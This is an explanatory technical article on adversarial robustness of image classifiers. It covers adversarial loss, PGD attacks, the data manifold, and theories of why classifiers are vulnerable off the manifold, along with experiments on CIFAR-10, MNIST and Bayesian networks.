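# Adversarial loss near the data manifold: on-manifold and off-manifold robustness

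## Adversarial loss, the ball around an input and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the alteration is too small for a person to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then labelled every altered picture printed in the paper "ostrich". Researchers have since measured a model's resistance to such changes by searching for the worst error it makes within a small region, called a ball, around each test input.

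Many researchers believe that real images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. If so, most of the ball around an input lies off that surface, at points unlike anything in the training data. Errors on and off the surface raise the measured loss in the same way, although they may have different causes.

### Ordinary loss and adversarial loss

A digital image is a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a point x with 3,072 coordinates, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The number of coordinates is called the ambient dimension.

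A classifier with parameters θ assigns a probability to each class. Its loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the probability of the correct label y falls; the usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the data:

ordinary loss = E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E stands for the average over inputs and labels from the data distribution. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at x with the largest loss over a set S of allowed perturbations δ:

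adversarial loss = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The label y stays fixed inside the maximum, whatever the value of δ. Adversarial training chooses θ to make the adversarial loss small, in practice by training on the worst perturbations that an attack finds. If this loss is close to zero, allowed perturbations can fool the model on only a negligible share of inputs.

The set S is nearly always a ball of radius ε, meaning all perturbations of size at most ε under some norm. The L2 norm is straight-line length, which gives a round ball, while the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, which gives a cube. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the most common setting for CIFAR-10 as an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, which lets every colour value move by about 3% of its range. All 3,072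 values may move at once, so a corner of this cube is at an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, from the centre, which is why a radius can only be interpreted together with its norm.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can check every point of a ball in 3,072 dimensions. Researchers search it with an attack, and the standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Under the L-infinity norm it runs as follows:

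1. Start at a random point inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each coordinate, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate increases.
3. Keep only the sign of each slope, and move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball: wherever a coordinate has moved more than ε from its original value, set it to the limit.
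5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising or the number of steps runs out.

The PGD update is x′ = Π( x + α · sign(∇L) ), where Π is the projection. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε. PGD increases the loss here; the "descent" in its name is on the negative of the loss.

PGD finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest one. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images. The runs ended at points that were far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues concluded that other attacks using only gradients would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

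The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and radius. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images and 0% robust accuracy at radius 8/255 under AutoAttack, a stronger group of attacks.

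### What the ball stands for

The adversarial loss counts every point in the ball as an example of class y. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the practical reason. Researchers would like to test a classifier on arbitrary inputs, but people have labelled only the dataset, and paying them to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore give the points near a labelled image the same label. The radius should be as large as possible without changing the class. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep perturbations invisible. If every point had a label, researchers would test on the whole space.

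The ball thus stands in for changes that should not alter the label. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), the researchers who introduced this setup meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems.

How well a ball around an input stands in for the inputs of the same class depends on the norm. Goodfellow compared distances on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. One image of a 4 was at L2 distance 2.83 from an image of a 9, while random noise that left a 4 legible had an L2 norm of 4.8. An L2 ball large enough to include the noise would therefore also include a different digit. Under the L-infinity norm, the noise was smaller, at 0.3, than the distance to the nearest different digit, at 0.76.

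At larger radii, however, the L-infinity ball can include images that people label differently from the original. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) shifted and rotated digits of other classes until they nearly coincided with a chosen image, used them to build perturbations inside the ball, and asked people to label the results. The automated method changed the human label in 21% of cases at radius 0.3 and 37% at radius 0.4, while images made by hand at radius 0.4 changed it in 88%. A model with a mathematical guarantee of 87% robust accuracy at radius 0.4 agreed with people on only 60% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-made ones, because it kept the original label, as it must to keep the adversarial loss low.

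These radii are about ten times the usual radius for CIFAR-10, where labels changing inside the ball are much less of a concern. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict on photographs once networks can withstand larger perturbations of them.

### The data manifold

The data manifold can be pictured as a smooth one-dimensional curve on a two-dimensional sheet of paper, with every possible data point lying on the curve. Each point on the curve has a tangent direction, along the curve, and a normal direction, at right angles to it. The curve passes through any small disc drawn around the point, but almost all of the disc's area is off the curve.

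A manifold generalises the curve to any number of dimensions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) models each class as a manifold of dimension k in a space of dimension d, and calls the union of these manifolds the data manifold. Here k is the intrinsic dimension and d − k is the codimension. The tangent directions at a point are the directions in which a path inside the manifold can pass through that point. They form a flat space of dimension k, and the normal directions fill the other d − k dimensions. A curve on paper has codimension 1, while a 20-dimensional manifold of CIFAR-10 images would have codimension 3,052.

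Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also consider the tube of radius ε around the manifold, which contains all points within distance ε of it. The tube has the full dimension d, however low the manifold's dimension is. A classifier that makes no errors under attack must classify every point in the tube correctly, although its training data came only from the manifold.

Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, give an informal reason to believe that images lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Recolouring the background of a photograph can give another natural photograph, whereas changing pixels at random only gives noise. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a dataset varies most, to CIFAR-10 and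 MNIST. On CIFAR-10, 98 of the 3,072 directions held 90% of the variance, and 216 held 95%. On MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions held 90%, and 153 held 95%.

Principal components describe a flat subspace, but a curved surface can span many of them even if it has few dimensions itself. Estimates of intrinsic dimension try to allow for this by using near neighbours. In a set of dimension k, the number of points within a short distance r of a given point grows like r to the power k, so doubling r doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a surface. The distances from a point to its nearest neighbours therefore give an estimate of k.

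In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated an intrinsic dimension of 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on how many neighbours they used, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 coordinates. To check the method, they generated artificial images from a network with only ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten. Salvatore and colleagues measured the dimension of the regions that networks assign to a class, and also found a dimension of about 20 for the natural images in single CIFAR-10 classes.

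The figure of 20 is rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven gave estimates between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gave 85. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that common estimators underestimate the true dimension when it is high, and by more as it grows, so it is safer to read such estimates as lower bounds.

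The data manifold is an idealisation. Strictly, a manifold has the same dimension everywhere and no branching points, so three lines that meet in a Y do not form a manifold, even though they are one-dimensional. Jones and Lanners argue that most real data have branches and varying dimension. Schulte and Rügamer point to evidence that image datasets look more like several separate manifolds, one for each class and not all of the same dimension. The arguments about adversarial loss mostly depend on a weaker assumption, that near a typical image only a few directions lead to other plausible images.

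### Random directions and the direction of an attack

Take a point on a 20-dimensional manifold in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10, and choose perpendicular axes so that 20 of them are tangent and 3,052 normal. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1. If the direction is random, no axis has an advantage, so each squared coordinate averages 1/3072. The 20 tangent ones together average

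20 / 3072 ≈ 0.0065

or 0.65% of the squared length. The other 99.35% points off the manifold. Doubt about the intrinsic dimension hardly affects the conclusion: with 216 tangent directions, the share would still be only 7%.

Counting dimensions describes typical directions, so it does not establish that attacks leave the manifold. PGD follows gradients, and the directions that do damage are very unlike random ones. Szegedy and colleagues fooled a small MNIST network on every training image with perturbations that averaged 0.065 per pixel. In the same network, random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused an error rate of 4.3%. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the boundary between classes is nearly flat, a random perturbation must be roughly √d times as long as the worst one to reach it, where d is the input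 dimension. This factor is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

For example, a linear classifier with score w·x + b has the same gradient everywhere, w, which can be split into a tangent part and a normal part. The shortest perturbation that changes the decision, in L2 length, points along w. The tangent part makes up a fraction |w_tangent|² / |w|² of its squared length, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The attack stays on the manifold if the classifier relies only on features that vary along it, no matter how many normal directions there are, but leaves the manifold if the classifier has large weights in normal directions.

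An attacker who may move only along the manifold needs a perturbation |w| / |w_tangent| times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. Training shapes w with data that vary along the manifold, so there is no reason to expect w to point in a random direction. If it did, this factor would be about √(3072/20), or 12.4, which agrees with a general result of Fawzi and colleagues for attacks within a random subspace.

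The split therefore depends on the model. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) tracks the tangent share of a network's gradient during training and compares it with the share expected of a random vector. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas and Bordt, 2023) shows theoretically that when a model is more robust off the manifold than on it, its gradients lie approximately along the manifold. The split also depends on the norm, because PGD under L-infinity keeps only the signs of the gradient, and taking the signs of a tangent vector does not generally give another tangent vector.

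### On-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example for an input x with label y. It is a perturbed version x̃, on the data manifold, that meets two conditions:

- the model's label for x̃ is not y;
- under the true data distribution p, y is still the most probable label: p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

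The second condition matters because real data include every class. One can gradually change a handwritten 5 into a 6 while passing only through plausible digits. Once the digit is more likely a 6 than a 5, a model that outputs 6 is right.

Stutz and colleagues found such examples with a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers (a latent code) into an image. A latent attack perturbs the code within a radius η and searches among the generator's outputs. PGD in pixel space is a ball attack, which searches the whole ball and can leave the manifold. Latent attacks made changes such as removing the tail of an 8, while ball attacks mostly produced what looks like random noise.

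An off-manifold adversarial example is a point in the ball that lies off the data manifold and that the model labels differently from y. The data distribution doesn't define a true label for such a point, because the conditional probability p(y | x̃) is the joint probability of image and label divided by the probability of the image, and both are zero off the manifold. For example, certain background pixels never vary in EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, so an image in which one of them has changed has probability zero.

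People can often label an input that lies off the data manifold. For example, they still read a 5 with faint specks as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues define an ideal labeller that returns either a class or, for inputs nobody could label, a "garbage class". They assume that people can label more inputs than the data distribution produces, but inputs far enough from the manifold all get the garbage class. Within a small ball around x, researchers give every point the label of x.

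There is a geometric case for borrowing it. Suppose the data lie on a flat subspace and z is a perturbation perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, for every point x′ of the subspace,

|x + z − x′|² = |x − x′|² + |z|²

The perturbation adds the same amount to the squared distance between the input and every possible data point, regardless of class. As Melamed and colleagues observe, it brings the input no closer to another class, so nothing in the data justifies a change in the model's output. On a curved manifold, this argument holds only approximately, and only for short perturbations.

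### The off-manifold hypothesis and the question it raises

The idea that adversarial examples lie where data almost never occur dates from the paper that introduced the term. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input would rarely hit. They compared them to the rational numbers: there are some arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, but a random draw practically never hits one. They wrote of pockets in "the manifold represented by the network", so they at most implied that the errors lie off the data manifold.

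Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that nobody had explained why training should scatter such pockets everywhere, and proposed a simpler explanation. The boundary between two classes crosses the data surface in the right place but also extends beyond it, where it may run close to the data. A small step off the surface towards the boundary then changes the predicted label. This can happen even with a flat boundary, and a random step would seldom go towards it.

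By 2018 the view that adversarial examples leave the data manifold was widely accepted, but Stutz and colleagues found only one earlier study with experimental evidence for it, and other researchers had reported adversarial examples on the manifold. The adversarial loss can't resolve this disagreement, because it measures the highest loss in the ball around an input, not where in the ball that loss occurs. A high adversarial loss could mean that the model has learned the classes incorrectly, or only that it behaves arbitrarily where no data constrained it.

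## Theory: why training leaves a classifier undetermined off the manifold

A classifier gives an output for every possible input, but training compares that output with a label only at the training examples. If the examples lie on a low-dimensional surface, many classifiers fit them equally well but behave differently off it. Theorists study which of these classifiers training produces and how fast its output changes as an input leaves the surface, and their results are clearest when the surface is flat.

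### Weights that training never changes

Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The network multiplies this pixel by a weight, and the product is always 0. Changing the weight can't affect the training loss, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. If an attacker brightens the pixel at test time, the product is no longer 0, and the random weight can affect the network's output.

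If the data lie in a linear subspace P (a flat surface through the origin), the same thing happens in every direction normal to P. Take a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = Σ_i u_i · max(0, w_i·x)

Neuron i computes the weighted sum w_i·x, replaces it with 0 if it is negative (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by an output weight u_i. The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. The weights w_i affect the loss on a training example x_j only through the product w_i·x_j, and the gradient of this product with respect to w_i is x_j itself. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is therefore some number c_ij times x_j. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w_i with

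w_i − η Σ_j c_ij x_j

Let n be any direction normal to P, so that n·x_j = 0 for every example. The component of the new weights along n is

n·w_i − η Σ_j c_ij (n·x_j) = n·w_i

which is what it was before the step. More steps or more examples from P make no difference.

The derivation does not use the later layers, so it also covers deeper networks whose first layer is fully connected. But it does depend on the optimiser. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so its steps can leave the subspace. The weight of a pixel that is always black still stays fixed under Adam.

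### The slope in normal directions

Melamed and colleagues used these frozen components to prove that such networks have adversarial examples. Shamir and colleagues had already suggested the dimpled manifold model, based on experiments, in which decision boundaries stay close to the data manifold, but no one had proved this for trained networks.

The theorems concern the network above. Each coordinate of w_i starts as a random draw with variance 1/d, which is a standard choice, and each u_i is +1/√m or −1/√m at random. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, changes the w_i but not the u_i. Write ℓ for the codimension of P, and take a point x₀ in P at which k of the m neurons are active, meaning that w_i·x₀ is not negative. (The letter k counts neurons here, not dimensions.)

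The gradient of the output with respect to the input is the sum of u_i w_i over the active neurons. Its normal part is the sum of their frozen components, each multiplied by ±1/√m. A frozen component has ℓ coordinates with variance 1/d, so its squared length is about ℓ/d. Training never uses the frozen components, so they are still independent random vectors at the end of it, and the squared lengths of independent random vectors add up on average. The expected total is k × (1/m) × (ℓ/d). With a margin for bad luck, Melamed and colleagues obtain

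|normal gradient| ≥ √( kℓ / 2md )

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The number of training examples does not appear in the bound, and the width matters only through the fraction of neurons that are active.

For a 20-dimensional subspace of the CIFAR-10 image space, with half the neurons active, the bound is √(0.25 × 3052/3072), or about 0.5. Suppose the output at x₀ is 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence. If the slope stayed constant, a step of length 2/0.5 = 4 normal to the subspace would bring the output to zero. An input whose coordinates are all about 1 in size has length √3072, or about 55, so the step is about 7% as long as the input.

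### From a steep slope to a changed label

The slope does not stay constant, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation and proved that it flips the sign of the output. Its direction is the sum of the frozen components of all neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum of those of all neurons with positive output weights. Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each neuron responds mainly to its own term. Moving in this direction raises the input to neurons with negative output weights and lowers the input to those with positive ones, and a long enough step turns a positive output negative. Moving in the opposite direction turns a negative output positive. Apart from the sign, the same direction works for every point of P, and only the step length depends on the point.

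The length is at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to N(x₀). The theorem also requires the codimension to be large relative to the width: ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) · log(m²d).

These constants are too loose to be informative about CIFAR-10. With d = 3,072 and ℓ = 3,052, the width condition allows at most eight neurons. If the output is 2 and k′ is a quarter of m, the bound on the step is about 91, which is longer than a typical input. The theorem does establish how the bound scales with dimension. For a fixed output and fixed proportions, it stays constant while the length of a typical input grows as √d, exceeding it at about 8,200 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues regard the width condition as a limitation of their proof technique and leave open whether a similar theorem holds for curved manifolds.

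### Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation

If random starting weights cause the problem, smaller starting weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues proved an upper bound to match the lower one. When the starting weights have standard deviation β, the normal gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Setting β = 1/(d√2) lowers this bound to 1/√d or less, which is 0.018 for CIFAR-10. By the constant-slope estimate, cancelling an output of 2 would then take a step of at least 111, twice the length of the input.

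L2 regularisation achieves the same thing gradually. It adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so every step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ. Gradients from the data counteract this shrinkage in the trained components, but the frozen components only shrink, and after T steps they have been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)^T. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they take about 87,000 steps to reach the 1/√d bound.

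Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on two datasets: points on a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and MNIST digits projected onto their first 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors and measured how far PGD had to move each of 200 points to change its label. Smaller starting weights made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks and to attacks normal to the data subspace, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks inside it. The theory predicts this last result because the frozen components don't affect how the network's output changes within P.

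### How long the frozen weights matter

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, objected that the frozen weights would stop mattering if training continued indefinitely. They relied on Lyu and Li's theorem that, in networks of this kind, once the loss is low enough, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges to one in which every w_i is a combination of training examples. The training examples lie in P, so their combinations do too, and the limiting direction has no normal part.

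This is consistent with the derivation above, because the normal part keeps its size while the rest of the weights grow, so its share of the total falls towards zero. In the CIFAR-10 example, training that raised the output from 2 to 10 would lengthen the required step from about 4 to about 20, because the normal slope would still be 0.5. The growth is slow, however, because the slope of the logistic loss falls roughly as e^(−q) when the output is q. Melamed and colleagues estimate that training effectively stops by the time the output at the least confident examples reaches the order of (log d)². Haldar and colleagues accept that starting values matter in finite training, but do not think they are the main cause of off-manifold vulnerability.

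In their own model, the cause of the vulnerability remains after training converges. The data form several clusters, each lying close to its own low-dimensional flat surface, and a random vector shifts each cluster within the full space. The shifts have components normal to the directions in which the data vary, so training does change the weights in those normal directions. On the training data, these weights only add constants to each neuron, but an attacker can exploit them.

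For this model, Haldar and colleagues bounded the perturbation length sufficient to change the label. As the codimension grows, the bound for off-manifold perturbations levels off under the L2 norm and approaches zero under L-infinity. If the shifts keep the same total length, raising the codimension from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts the L-infinity bound by a factor of about eight. The bound for on-manifold perturbations does not approach zero under either norm.

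Each cluster in this model has its own shift and its own label, so a point's position in the normal directions carries information about its class. The perturbation in the proof moves the point towards the shifts of the other class. The normal directions therefore differ somewhat from the black pixel, because a network that uses them responds to class information rather than leftover noise.

### Experiments with added dimensions

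The theory predicts that adding dimensions without adding information makes a classifier less robust. Haldar and colleagues tested this by putting grey borders around MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide enlarges the image from 784 to 1,156 pixels and leaves the distances between images unchanged. Networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool under both the L2 and the L-infinity norm. On simulated data, small starting weights and weight decay made networks only slightly more robust.

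Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. Going from 64 to 320 pixels a side multiplied the ambient dimension by 25, from 12,288 to 307,200, but one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 21 to 23. All the networks reached 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were less robust to PGD. These attacks used the L-infinity norm, so at the same radius they could move the largest images five times as far in L2 distance as the smallest, which may explain part of the drop in robustness. The border experiment avoids this problem because it used the L2 norm.

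*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) adds a more direct test, in which classifiers were trained on images with extra pixels inserted, then attacked by altering any of the pixels. Resetting only the inserted pixels to their training values restored robustness, so almost all of the vulnerability came from the inserted dimensions.

### Curved manifolds

The frozen-weights argument fails on a curved manifold, which can bend through every dimension of the space. The training examples then span the whole space, so no component of the weights is frozen. The data still leave the classifier undetermined off the manifold, for a more general reason.

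Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that the values of a smooth function on a manifold place no restriction on its slopes in normal directions. To see why, choose coordinates near a point so that the first few run along the manifold and the others, written t₁, t₂ and so on, are zero on it. Given a function f on the manifold and any desired normal slopes v₁, v₂ and so on, define

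F = f + v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + …

On the manifold every t is zero, so F equals f. The slope of F in the direction of t₁ is v₁, which can be any number. The rest of the proof joins such local patches into one smooth function over the whole space.

Anders and colleagues wanted to show that explanations of a classifier's decisions can mislead, since many rely on the gradient. In one example, a bank scores loan applicants by gender and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The bank then adds a third feature, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and the classifier now appears to depend on money rather than gender.

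In the same example, a slope normal to the manifold makes the new classifier less robust. If a typing error changes the tax entry by 0.001 and leaves income alone, the new classifier's score moves by 1, while the original classifier's score stays the same because it ignores the tax entry. The two have identical training and test errors, so testing on real applicants can't show which one is robust.

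Anders and colleagues did the same to image classifiers. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the first while its gradient formed a picture of the number 42. On CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), the gradients had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. Projecting the gradients of both networks onto estimated tangent directions made them look alike again, which suggests that the manipulation was mostly in normal directions.

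The theorem establishes which classifiers exist but doesn't predict which one ordinary training will find. It allows a classifier's slopes normal to the manifold to be zero or enormous. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to readouts of language-model activations, and points out that behaviour off the manifold isn't arbitrary, because regularisation and the network's capacity shape it.

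### Averaging over many networks

If the data don't determine a network's slopes normal to the manifold, different networks trained on the same data should have different normal slopes, and averaging over the networks might cancel them. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that the slopes cancel under idealised conditions. A Bayesian neural network is a probability distribution over the weights of a network. It gives more probability to weights that fit the data better, and its prediction is the average prediction of networks drawn from the distribution.

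The proof assumes unlimited data, very large networks and complete training. Under these assumptions, every network in the distribution reaches the lowest possible loss everywhere on the data manifold. The loss is therefore constant along the manifold, and its gradient has no component tangent to it. If the data filled a ball around a point, no direction would be normal to the manifold and the gradient there would be zero. In this limit, a network can be vulnerable to gradient attacks only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the surrounding space.

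For the part of the gradient normal to the manifold, Carbone and colleagues use a construction like that of Anders and colleagues. For any network with normal gradient v at a point, there is another network that agrees with it on the manifold but has normal gradient −v at that point, so both fit the data equally well. If the prior favours neither, they receive equal probability, and their normal gradients cancel in the average.

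Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the gradient at points on the manifold, whereas the adversarial loss depends on the whole ball. PGD's random starting point is nearly always off the manifold, where the theorem does not apply. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that no real network reaches the limit and that there is no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to it.

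Their experiments seemed to show that the effect holds in practice. They sampled networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which is accurate but needs a lot of computation, and reported 97% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at radius 0.1. But changing every pixel by 0.1 up or down at random reduced accuracy to 85%. This should have raised doubts, because random noise did more damage than an attack designed to find the worst case.

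Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found errors in the code that had made the attack fail. The attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks instead of taking the gradient of the loss of their averaged prediction. The class scores were so large that the calculation overflowed and returned a gradient of exactly zero for many images. The code also applied softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, twice. With these errors corrected, accuracy under PGD fell from the reported 97% to 2.19%. For networks sampled with an approximation that needs less computation, it fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

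Feng and colleagues also trained their own Bayesian networks with four methods and found them no more robust than ordinary networks. They do not dispute the theorem, but they reject the experiments in a successor paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which claims that Bayesian networks also resist attacks that don't use gradients. The cancellation of normal slopes is therefore a result about an ideal limit, and there is no good evidence that practical Bayesian networks benefit from it.

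### Directions that training learns slowly

Real data usually vary a little in every direction, unlike the data considered so far, which either had no extent in a normal direction or varied along a perfectly thin surface. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026) builds its account on this small variation, and it uses "off-manifold" in a different sense. On-manifold directions are those in which the data vary a lot, and off-manifold directions are those in which they vary little. An off-manifold direction in this sense can contain information about the class, and training does constrain the weights there, but slowly.

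The delay comes from using one learning rate for all directions. Close to its minimum, the loss in each direction is roughly a parabola with some curvature h. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining error in that direction by 1 − ηh. If η is more than 2/h, the error grows, so the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for every direction. For logistic loss, the curvature in a direction is roughly proportional to the variance of the data along it.

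If the data spread 100 times as far in one direction as in another, the curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000. A learning rate that removes the high-variance error in one step then removes only 0.01% of the remaining low-variance error per step, so reducing that error to a tenth takes about 23,000 steps. Numerical analysts call such a problem ill-conditioned. Haldar and colleagues proved, for logistic regression and for two-layer networks without ReLU, that the number of steps needed in low-variance directions grows with the square of the ratio of the spreads. As the low variance approaches zero, the number of steps grows without limit, so the frozen weights can be seen as the extreme case.

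Slow learning matters only if the classifier needs the low-variance directions. Haldar and colleagues give the example of telling birds from insects. Birds mostly have longer wings, but the largest insects have longer wings than the smallest birds. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of the animals, but to separate the rest the classifier also needs the presence of a beak, which varies much less.

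A case with two features, a and b, shows how this leads to adversarial examples. In class A, a runs from −1 to 9 and b is always 1. In class B, a runs from −9 to 1 and b is always −1. The classes overlap in a and are fully separate in b. Consider classifiers that choose class A when

s·a + b > 0

The most robust classifier has s = 0. It ignores a, and every example is at distance 1 from its boundary. Gradient descent learns to use a before b, so s starts high and falls as the weight on b catches up. Once s is below 1, the classifier labels every example correctly, but some examples can still be very close to the boundary. At s = 0.9, the class A example with a = −1 has a score of only 0.1, and its distance from the boundary is 0.1/√(0.9² + 1²), or about 0.07. A perturbation of about that size can change its label, compared with 1 for the most robust classifier.

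The shortest such perturbation is not off-manifold even in the new sense, because 45% of its squared length is in the high-variance direction. Also, only examples near one end of the overlap are this vulnerable. A class A example with a = 4 is at a distance of 3.4. The theory explains how a classifier with no training errors can have a poor margin, but two features are not enough to explain why ordinary image classifiers fail on nearly every image.

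Haldar and colleagues also proved that the loss falls quickly until it reaches a threshold, after which further progress depends on the slow directions. The threshold is proportional to the overlap between the classes in the high-variance directions. If the classes don't overlap there, the threshold is zero and the classifier can become robust using the high-variance directions alone. If they overlap slightly, the loss soon gets close to zero and training appears to have finished, although the margin is still far from its best value.

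### Long training and second-order methods

If slow convergence causes the vulnerability, much longer training should improve robustness, and so should an optimiser that adjusts the step to the curvature. Newton's method does this by dividing the gradient by the curvature in each direction, so it takes long steps where the loss is flat. Calculating exact curvatures takes too much computation for a neural network, but an approximation called KFAC is practical for small ones.

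In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, Haldar, Xing and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) without adversarial examples. The training loss was near zero after about 10 epochs. After that, accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, but accuracy under L-infinity PGD kept rising. It rose faster with KFAC, and at radius 0.3 it reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. An ordinarily trained MNIST network usually reaches 3.5% at this radius.

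On CIFAR-10, KFAC was too demanding for the single graphics processor available, so the classifier was trained with Adam for 4,000 epochs. Its accuracy under PGD at radius 8/255 reached about 60%, compared with cited figures of 0% for ordinary training and 47% for adversarial training with a ball attack.

A network that has never seen an adversarial example would thus be more robust than one trained to resist them. PGD alone is weak evidence for such a surprising claim. As a network becomes more confident, its loss and the gradient of its loss shrink, and the computed gradient can eventually round to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if adversarial examples are nearby. The attacks on Bayesian networks failed in a similar way. The theory predicts that robust accuracy will rise throughout long training, but a failing attack would produce the same result. Attacks that need no gradients,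 or that use the class scores directly instead of the loss, could distinguish between the two explanations, but the 2024 version reports only PGD.

Longer training did not improve the robustness of networks with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to earlier theoretical work, which holds that batch normalisation steers training towards equal margins for all examples rather than the largest possible margin. Many modern image classifiers use batch normalisation, so even if the gains on the other networks are real, they may not extend to these classifiers.

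### Why reducing the dimension does not restore robustness

Haldar and colleagues note that training a network only on the leading principal components of the data does not, in practice, produce the robustness expected from the frozen-weights account, even though such a network would have no frozen weights.

One likely reason is that the manifold is curved. It takes 216 principal components to capture 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, whereas estimates of its intrinsic dimension are around 20. The data span all 216 dimensions, so no weights are frozen, but at any image about 196 of the 216 directions are normal to the manifold. The theorem of Anders and colleagues also applies in this smaller space, so training leaves the slopes in those 196 directions undetermined.

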